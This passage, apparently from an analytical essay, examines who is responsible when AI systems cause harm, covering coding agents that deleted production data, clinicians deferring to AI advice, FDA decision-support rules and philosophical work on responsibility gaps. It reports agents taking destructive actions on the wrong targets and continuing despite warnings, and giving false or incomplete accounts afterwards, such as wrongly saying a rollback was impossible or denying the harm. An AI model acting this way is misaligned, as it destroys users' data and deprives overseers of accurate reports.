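The agent's account of itself may be wrong, because models' reports about themselves are often unreliable. It is better to check what the agent read and wrote before the deletion, especially whether anything showed which environment the volume belonged to. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of evidence in 164 harmful sessions with two of their models. In 64 of them, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard but never named the hazard in its own text before acting. An agent can produce a long list of things it should have checked and may not have considered any of them at the time.

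An agent's contrite explanation can badly mislead the user. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described how to do so. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent said. Agents can also understate the harm. In the replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message, or denied it, in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

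The confession does support Crane's complaint about safeguards that exist only in writing. Leung and colleagues argue that an instruction is not a boundary if the system can still do what the instruction forbids. They are right about control, but instructions can still be good evidence of intention. Crane's rule against guessing and Lemkin's eleven warnings did not restrain the agents, yet they show fairly clearly what each man did not want. The rules in the agent's confession are therefore better evidence of Crane's intentions than of the agent's.

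Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that much of the internet still sided against him.

### Later incidents

The three cases are part of a larger pattern. Wang and colleagues collected reports of incidents up to October 2026 and kept the 199 in which they could confirm the facts and an agent's own action had caused the harm. Incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, presumably in part because agents were more widely used and the press was more interested. Of the 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration, 62 had no attacker, and the most common cause was that the agent acted on the wrong target.

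Several reports from the summer of 2026 fit that description. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 unlimited rights and lost a live database that the model had taken for a test one. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the same model mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it, and explained, "Sorry, typo". The model made much the same kind of mistake as the PocketOS agent but wrote a much shorter confession, so the length of an apology is little help in judging what went wrong.

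Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's safety system automatically switched the developer to a different model before the deletion. The switch may have contributed to the deletion. Anyone who considers a coding agent part of its user's mind has to explain how a company could replace that part in the middle of a task.

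In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had two serious outages, and *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts the loss from the first at about 120,000 orders. The Financial Times again reported a link to AI, and Amazon again objected, saying that only one of its recent incidents had involved an AI tool and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Here the roles were reversed, because a person took the step and intended it, though acting on a false belief that the tool had supplied. "User error" fits this case more naturally than Kiro's, but it still leaves out where the error came from.

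The replications can also be used to test whether agents intend the damage they do. For the incidents that each model repeated most often, Wang and colleagues added a warning to everything the agent read. The warning stated the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the production database. The models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions without the warning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 40 sessions with it. The warning would have given it no reason to stop if it had been trying to destroy the data.

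The warning worked less well on the other four models, which caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. In a separate analysis of 208 harmful sessions, Wang and colleagues found 42 in which the agent kept choosing the harmful step despite a warning. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 37 of these. This doesn't show that those agents wanted the data gone, since a tactical bomber also goes ahead knowing that civilians will die, without wanting their deaths. But an agent that has just read the warning can't plausibly claim, as the PocketOS agent did, that it thought the deletion would affect only staging.

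People can also lose the excuse that the damage was unforeseeable. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, includes a case in which a developer's agent changed the settings for a website's user accounts and destroyed existing users' data. The agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the accounts again. This time the developer caught the problem and told the agent to stop and only plan a recovery. If he had approved the second set of changes without reading them, he still wouldn't have intended the loss, but he could hardly have called it unforeseeable.

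## Whose judgement is it when a clinician follows an AI recommendation?

A coding agent carries out its own plan for a person's goal, whereas in medicine a person usually carries out the plan. Clinical decision support software takes a patient's details and recommends a diagnosis, test or drug, and a clinician decides whether to act on the recommendation. If she prescribes the drug, she clearly does so intentionally. But the plan may have come from the software, so it is less clear whose judgement the prescription expresses.

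### Three ways to agree

Suppose a patient is always tired and a blood test suggests an underactive thyroid. An AI system recommends levothyroxine, which replaces the missing hormone, and the doctor prescribes it. She could have come to agree with the system in three ways.

- **Independently:** she had already decided on levothyroxine before she opened the recommendation.
- **By checking:** she hadn't made up her mind, but she read the system's reasons, found a second blood test that confirmed the first, and was persuaded.
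- **By deferring:** she prescribed levothyroxine because the system recommended it.

The prescription looks the same in every case, but the doctor's answer to Anscombe's "Why?" depends on how she reached it. If she decided independently or checked the recommendation, she can explain why this patient needs this drug, and the decision to treat is hers even if the software suggested it first. The same is true of a programmer who reads a suggested line of code and keeps it. If the doctor deferred, she can only say that the system recommended the drug, and her decision was to rely on the system.

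Relying on an AI recommendation can be a good decision. Doctors rely every day on laboratories and specialists whose work they can't redo. If a clinician knows that the system has a good record with patients like hers, she has a good reason to defer, and we can fairly ask her to give it. If she deferred because the waiting room was full, her reason is understandable but has nothing to do with the patient.

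Giving a doctor a bad recommendation is one way to find out whether she checks the advice or defers to it. If the system recommended levothyroxine before anyone had repeated the blood test, a doctor who checks would notice the missing test and wait, while one who defers would prescribe the drug. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which included a study of nine primary care physicians, describes one who rejected exactly this advice. Other researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

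### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, got the model's real recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

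Doctors given the real recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctor's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the real recommendations and 76.1% with the errors.

These doctors didn't copy all of the model's advice, since a group that did would presumably have got only about half of the diagnoses right. But their training and their freedom to ignore the model didn't fully protect them from its errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

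The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had prepared. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Radiologists would probably stop trusting real software that was wrong this often, so the figures may exaggerate the problem in practice. Still, we can't assume that one of these radiologists who agreed with a correct suggestion had seen the same thing in the image herself.

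*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports some reassuring evidence from a trial with real patients. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They concluded that the doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's text. But the similarity between the notes doesn't show what those doctors would have done with bad advice.

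### When the AI does better alone

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In another experiment, with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, AI assistance did not improve accuracy on average. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* attributes this to the radiologists giving the AI's output less weight than it deserved.

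In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on this with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each analysed a written case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Some of the 70 US doctors saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, and the others wrote theirs first.

| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
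|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctors who wrote their own analysis, then saw the AI's | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that adding a doctor improved on the AI alone.

A later trial with a stronger model found a clearer gap. The current version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) includes an April 2026 trial in which 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. Had they added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the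 plans they wrote and the model's answers.

So the best available plan was often one that neither the doctor nor the model had produced. It isn't clear why the doctors left so much out. A doctor who leaves out a blood test has made a judgement, even if a poor one, only if they read far enough down the list to consider it. Those who used the AI sent it fewer than two messages per case on average, so it is doubtful that they weighed every suggestion.

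These results make it harder to insist that the decision should always be the doctor's. A patient would presumably prefer the right treatment based on a computer's judgement to the wrong one based on a doctor's. But the trials used written cases, in which somebody had already gathered the facts. With a real patient, the doctor has to ask the questions and do the examination, and she may know things that never reach the software.

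Agreement between a doctor and an AI can also be less independent than it looks. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues measured how often the AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI hadn't seen the doctor's answers and in 48% when it had, even though it was instructed to disregard them. If a doctor enters her diagnosis before asking for a second opinion, the AI may just repeat it.

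### Does showing the reasons help?

One possible remedy for deference is to show doctors the evidence behind a recommendation so that they can check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. The 46 physicians answered each of 16 questions alone before seeing CORA's answer and the cited passages. They then rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

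The participants first answered alone, so the researchers could see who changed their mind and when. The participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician wrong: physician switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
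| CORA was wrong and the physician right: physician held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The worrying result is in the bottom row, where in 15 of 23 cases physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one after reading a passage they thought supported the change. No passage could have supported a wrong answer, but a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the AI's conclusion.

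When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the right answer about a third of the time, nearly always after judging that a citation supported CORA. Checking the evidence therefore protected patients only partly. But it would be unfair to call this blind deference. These physicians had looked at the evidence and could have given a reason for switching, so in one sense the mistaken judgement was their own.

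The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have been persuaded by the answer first and read the passage generously.

Other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. But MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians, while people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Participants diagnosed from images, so perhaps the clinicians could check the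 AI's claims against what they saw, whereas CORA's users had only text.

Showing the AI's uncertainty might also help doctors decide when to rely on it. In the work on chest X-rays, assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain advice made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the research, proposes letting the AI read the scans it is confident about, giving the rest to clinicians, and showing them its advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians would then wrongly defer to the AI less often on the hard scans, but no clinician would judge the easy ones.

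### What jurors make of disagreement

A doctor who disagrees with an AI system may also have to defend herself in court. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found.

Participants in a study judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the AI had missed it too, they sided with the patient half of the time, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% judged against the radiologist for the same mistake, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software.

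Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI erred. Some learned its false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that contain the abnormality. When the AI had also missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one-third. Perhaps they reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if software that rarely misses one had missed it. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also helped radiologists whose AI had disagreed with them, presumably by reminding participants that software raises false alarms.

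These results give radiologists a reason to order another scan whenever the AI flags something, even when they see nothing wrong. If a radiologist clears a flagged patient and is wrong, the flag becomes evidence against her, while no jury will hear about the times she was right. But the hospital employs her partly to overrule false alarms, and ordering a scan for every flag may put patients through tests they don't need. The experiment covered only missed findings, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed someone.

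In 2026, Bernstein and colleagues tested with 282 participants whether people blame a radiologist less for an error if the radiologist also read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions of their story, the AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Penn State reports that nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if they had also read it beforehand. Participants seem to have given credit for an independent judgement even though it was wrong, but they may also have been crediting the extra care of a second reading. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too, and that such experiments can't predict real verdicts.

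The order that looks best to a jury, in which the doctor makes a judgement before seeing the AI's, may not be best for patients. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who wrote their own analysis first. The two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, and diagnosing from a written case isn't the same as reading a scan. But a hospital could have to choose between protecting its doctors' independence and getting the most benefit from the software.

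### The FDA's test of independent review

US law also cares whether a clinician can judge a recommendation for herself. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, so its maker can sell it without following the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA explains how it applies the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised twice in January 2026. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet four conditions:

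- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision, and isn't meant to replace or direct her judgement.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that analyzes brain scans or mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device however well it explains its output. The fourth condition matters more for language models that work from a written case. At a public briefing in March, transcribed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an FDA official said that a product built on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review.

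The 2026 guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation. Software that gives a specific output instead of a list of options normally fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

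According to the guidance, automation bias may lead clinicians to follow bad advice, or to fail to act because the software didn't prompt them, and urgency makes both more likely. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble may be exempt from regulation, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours isn't, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review the basis for the prediction.

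### Is the test realistic?

The FDA's test depends on whether the software is meant to make review possible, so a product can pass even if its users review badly. Chanda and colleagues gave physicians conditions that were in some ways ideal for review. The system showed them the passages behind each answer, highlighted the relevant sentences, and made them rate every passage before they could continue. They were not in an emergency, although they had only about two minutes per question. When CORA was wrong but the physicians thought a citation supported it, most of those who had first answered correctly gave up their answer.

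Independent review is also poorly suited to finding what a recommendation leaves out. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools, and found that more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. A doctor can read the basis for every recommendation on the screen and find nothing wrong, but the screen shows nothing about a test that was never recommended. She needs to have thought about the case herself to notice that the test is missing.

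In the FDA's defence, showing the basis for a recommendation does some good. Physicians who thought that none of CORA's citations supported its answer resisted wrong answers 92% of the time. The test also seems reasonable for a simple tool, such as one that warns of a drug interaction and links to the official label, because the doctor can check the warning against the label. Congress wrote the four conditions in 2016, so the FDA can't drop any of them, though it can decide what evidence to ask for.

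Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. A company could plant wrong recommendations in its product during testing, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many of the errors doctors catch. The guidance says developers may need to test usability in some cases, but at the March briefing the official said the FDA had no specific recommendations on which tests would show that a product meets the fourth condition.

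Some regulated devices don't depend on a clinician's review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It advises either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the photographs. A family doctor who acts on the result defers to it completely, and it would be odd to call the reading hers. But the FDA reviewed a clinical trial of the device's accuracy before allowing its sale. When software is exempt from regulation because doctors can check its recommendations, its maker doesn't have to give the FDA a trial like that, or evidence that doctors do catch its mistakes.

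## If nobody intended the harm, can anyone fairly be blamed?

Suppose IDx-DR misses the damage in a diabetic patient's eye, and she loses some of her sight. Her doctor only passed on the result, and the company's engineers had tested the device carefully. Nobody meant to harm her. A drunk driver doesn't mean to injure anyone either, but he can be blamed for choosing to drink and drive. It is harder to say what the doctor or the engineers did wrong.

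### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary products. We hold a man responsible if he burns down his house with a candle, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. In each case, responsibility goes to whoever had control. A manufacturer who explains in an instruction manual how a machine will behave passes control of it to the user.

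A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The manufacturer also couldn't simply have removed the error, because making errors is part of learning by trial and error.

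In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent, since they may have warned the army about the risk and couldn't predict every choice the machine would make. We hold an officer responsible when shells land off target, but a weapon that picks its own targets isn't much like a stray shell. Punishing the machine would require making it suffer, which Sparrow doubts is possible. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to be responsible themselves.

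Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she could foresee and control what caused it.
2. The people who build some machines can't foresee or control everything those machines do.
3. Neither can the people who use them.
4. The machines can't deserve blame themselves.
5. There is nobody else to blame.
6. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm these machines do.
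7. But for some of that harm, somebody ought to be to blame.

Without premise 7, the harm would be an accident and there would be no responsibility gap. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Sparrow defends premise 7 for war, where he thinks a dead soldier's family are entitled to know who was responsible and why the soldier died. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical. Matthias thinks people won't give up learning machines, so they will have to deal with the gap.

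An AI agent can be unpredictable even if it doesn't retrain itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour may depend on the developer's instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. Nobody controls all of these. The calendar agent's developer had never heard of the client, and the manager didn't know that the agent would keep whichever meeting was larger.

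### Which premise is false?

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people who think the gap can't be closed "fatalists" and people who think it isn't a real problem "deflationists". Most replies fall between these two positions.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejects premise 3, that users lack control. He accepts that automated cars and military robots have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but denies that they act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. As *Instrumental Robots* explains the argument, supervised agency is a way of acting together. We should therefore ask who is responsible for a joint action rather than look for one individual who controlled everything.

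This fits Thursday, when the manager worked through the clashes with her agent. It fits Davos less well, since Heyneman was asleep while his agent negotiated, though he had started it and could have limited what it spent. De Jong (2019) objects, in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, that the people involved may not be collaborating with each other. Crane, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic all had some influence over the deletion at PocketOS, but they weren't jointly supervising anything.

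A simpler reply is that premise 1 is too strict. We blame someone who fires a gun into the air over a city, even though he can't foresee where the bullet will land. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attribute the equivalent point about AI to Himmelreich and Johnson, which is that somebody chose to use a machine that could be expected to behave unpredictably. The usual answer, which Vallor and Vierkant take from Daniel Tigard, is that refusing to use such machines would be a mistake once they do more good than the alternatives.

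But people also choose how to use a machine, including what it may do without asking. Neither Matthias nor Sparrow denies that carelessness deserves blame. Sparrow makes an exception for negligent programmers, and Matthias allows that the elevator company might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings. So the responsibility gap covers only harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care.

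That leaves fewer cases in which nobody can fairly be blamed. None of the three coding incidents is clearly one of them, because each involved permissions or safeguards that somebody could have set up better. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests that evidence of a negligent policy for running an agent could shift the balance of blame.

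Other philosophers doubt that there is a special responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists Tigard and Königs among those who challenge or deny it. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* describes two ways to do this. One is to say that no responsibility needs assigning. The other is to say that ordinary ideas about responsibility already pick out the right person.

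Tigard observes that we hold owners accountable when their dogs bite, although nobody can predict every bite and the dog isn't responsible. We also demand that people do better in future without always thinking they deserve to suffer for the past. This is a good reason to doubt that AI leaves us helpless. It doesn't quite answer the original argument, though, because an owner who took every precaution may owe the victim money without deserving anyone's resentment. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates a gap in culpability from a gap in accountability, and we can close the accountability gap while the culpability gap remains.

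*Uncovering the gap* (2025) rejects premise 5, that there is nobody else to blame. It argues that the responsibility gap is really one of two older problems. Either many people each contributed a little, which philosophers call the problem of many hands, or a group is responsible, as people might say of the hospital team that voted on the antibiotic. Old problems can still get worse, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that with autonomous agents, responsibility could become "so diffuse as to lose its bite".

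People can also fill a gap deliberately. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* takes the philosopher John Danaher's idea that people can take responsibility on themselves and applies it to a radiologist who defers to software she can't check. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, adds that a gap is worth filling only under certain conditions. Among them, the threatened harm must be more than trivial, there must be reasons to call on a particular person to address it, and there must be no other way to achieve the same good. The patient's lost sight would meet the condition about harm, though a late elevator probably wouldn't.

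### Somebody to answer the patient

Vallor and Vierkant reject premise 1 because people don't meet its standard either. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and unnoticed biases affect decisions, and that people often invent reasons for what they did, though some of these findings are disputed. If blame required full knowledge and control of our own behaviour, we could rarely blame anyone.

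Their alternative starts from the purpose of blame. In it, being responsible is more like a skill people have to keep up, such as mountain biking, than a fixed trait. Other people's anger and hurt help us improve, but only if we are exposed to them.

They compare two wrong diagnoses, each of which leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the mistake and can't explain it even in hindsight. The patient still knows who must answer to him, and his distress may make her check with a colleague next time. In the second, the patient uploads his results and gets the diagnosis from an autonomous system. A medical professional works with software engineers and data scientists to check samples of the system's output, and none of them has met the patient. It isn't clear which of them should answer to him, or why.

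Vallor and Vierkant then suppose that a single doctor had invented, built and deployed the system. She might understand its error no better than the team did, but she would plainly be the one to answer for it. So the missing element is a person whom the patient trusted and who is exposed to his reaction, rather than knowledge or control. They call the absence of such a person a "vulnerability gap".

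Giving the victim a human to confront doesn't close this gap. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent whose computer has already determined how a stranded passenger will be rebooked. She has to face his anger, but she didn't cause the problem and can't fix it.

There was no such gap on Tuesday, because the client could complain to the manager, who would presumably be embarrassed and more careful next time. Shambaugh had no one like that to complain to, because the operator of the agent that attacked him came forward only anonymously. Vallor and Vierkant's view helps explain why that matters even if the operator never ordered the attack.

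But a person can be answerable for harm without deserving blame for it. If a passing driver scrapes a car you have borrowed, you owe the owner an explanation and some help with the police report, though you did nothing wrong. Restoring answerability would give the patient someone to talk to without settling how much blame that person deserves.

### Calculating a degree of blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a formula for this that doesn't mention intention. It compares what a person did, *a*, with something else she could have done, *a′*. First we find how much more likely the harm was because she chose *a*:

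δ = max(0, P(harm if *a*) − P(harm if *a′*)).

Then we reduce the result if the alternative would have cost her more:

degree of blame = δ × [*N* − max(*c*(*a′*) − *c*(*a*), 0)] / *N*.

Here *c* is the cost of an action, and *N* is a number larger than the cost of any alternative. Cost reduces blame because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could have saved him only by dying himself. The larger *N* is, the less cost excuses a person. We repeat the calculation for every alternative and take the highest result.

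Suppose the calendar agent has a setting that makes it ask before cancelling a meeting with anyone outside the firm, and the manager didn't bother to turn it on. The figures below are invented and are in minutes of her time.

| What she could have done | Chance of losing the client meeting | Cost | Degree of blame if *N* = 100 | Degree of blame if *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the setting off (her choice) | 30% | 0 | | |
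| Turn the setting on | 5% | 10 | 0.25 × 90/100 = 0.225 | 0.25 × 990/1,000 ≈ 0.248 |
| Do the calendar herself | 1% | 90 | 0.29 × 10/100 = 0.029 | 0.29 × 910/1,000 ≈ 0.264 |

With *N* at 100, her degree of blame is 0.225 and comes from not turning on the setting. With *N* at 1,000, it is 0.264 and comes from using the agent at all. The second result seems harsh, since an hour and a half is a long time to spend avoiding a fairly small risk. But in both cases she bears some blame for a cancellation she didn't intend.

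Even if the manager thought the risk was tiny, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities she *should* have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning about heart conditions can't excuse himself by saying he believed it was safe. If the manager could have learned from the agent's instructions that it cancels meetings without asking, her 30% still applies. If she had no way to know, and a reasonable person would have thought the setting cut the risk from 2% to 1%, her degree of blame for leaving it off falls to 0.01 × 90/100 = 0.009. On this account, a responsibility gap is a case in which everyone's degree of blame is close to zero.

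The formula doesn't determine whether an action was wrong overall. Under the formula, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto one is fully blameworthy for that one death. To judge him fairly, we also have to know that he was trying to save the five.

It also gives odd results for groups. If every fisherman in a village expects the others to overfish, each can truthfully say that his own restraint would have made little difference. Each therefore gets a low number, even though together they are almost wholly to blame for depleting the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this "disconcerting" and leave the solution to further work. At PocketOS, by contrast, Crane and Railway could both get high numbers if each should have known about the risk, and Railway's blame wouldn't reduce Crane's. Either a narrower token or a delay on deletions would have saved the database.

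### How people assign blame and credit

Experiments can test whether people find anyone to blame, though not who deserves blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility as another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could only give warnings and was either on or off. Some participants read that the cars crashed, and others read that the driver avoided a crash. They rated each party's responsibility from −100 to 100.

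| Change in average rating when the assistant was on | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 28 points lower | 43 points lower |
| AI assistant | 47 points higher | 137 points higher |

Participants therefore moved some responsibility from the driver to the assistant, although they also described the assistant as a tool. Whether the assistant spoke or just vibrated the steering wheel made no difference. In a follow-up with 194 people, the car had a warning device without AI, and participants did not hold the device more responsible for a crash when it was switched on.

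That contrast is clearer for the device than for the driver. Drivers with the ordinary device switched on also got ratings 17 points lower, although this change wasn't significant in the researchers' main analysis. So the evidence that people hold AI responsible is better than the evidence that AI, rather than any warning system, makes them hold the driver less responsible.

The assistant also got more credit than blame. Participants rated the active assistant 68 points less responsible than the driver after a crash, but about equally responsible when the driver avoided the crash. Longin and colleagues suggest that people may set a higher standard for agency when something has gone wrong, or may treat AI like human advisers, whom people tend to see as more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions also treat praise and blame differently, but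 by requiring intention only for praise. Under these definitions, the manager would deserve no praise for avoiding the cancelled client if she had turned out to be a fraudster.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the user less responsible when the story included a developer, particularly when the AI had a moderate degree of agency. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about as harshly for ignoring safety tests to make money as for never running any. People seem to divide responsibility among the humans and judge the AI separately, so a user can't count on the AI's presence to excuse her, but people may blame her less if somebody mentions the company that built it.

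People's sense of their own part in an action may shift as well. Vallor and Vierkant describe an artist who types a description into an image generator, picks one of the results and perhaps edits it. She knows what she is submitting and has full control over whether to submit it. Yet Vallor and Vierkant say that in online conversations, users of these tools seem unmoved by complaints that the images borrow from other artists without credit, though they would be ashamed to be caught copying by hand. This is an impression rather than an experimental result, and people who argue online may be unusually thick-skinned. But it fits the die-rolling study by Köbis and colleagues, where people cheated most when they only had to turn a dial.

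### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can similarly absorb blame to protect the technology's reputation. The person nearest the accident takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Pilots are supposed to know to lower the nose in a stall. But the plane was soon at such a steep angle that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, as though he had done the wrong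 thing. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish explains that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so only the humans could have.

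Blaming only the operator can be unfair even when the operator did something wrong. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a television show on her phone. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. If she was watching a show, she deserves blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that mostly drove itself and stepping in within seconds, and research on pilots has long found that attention drops as automation increases.

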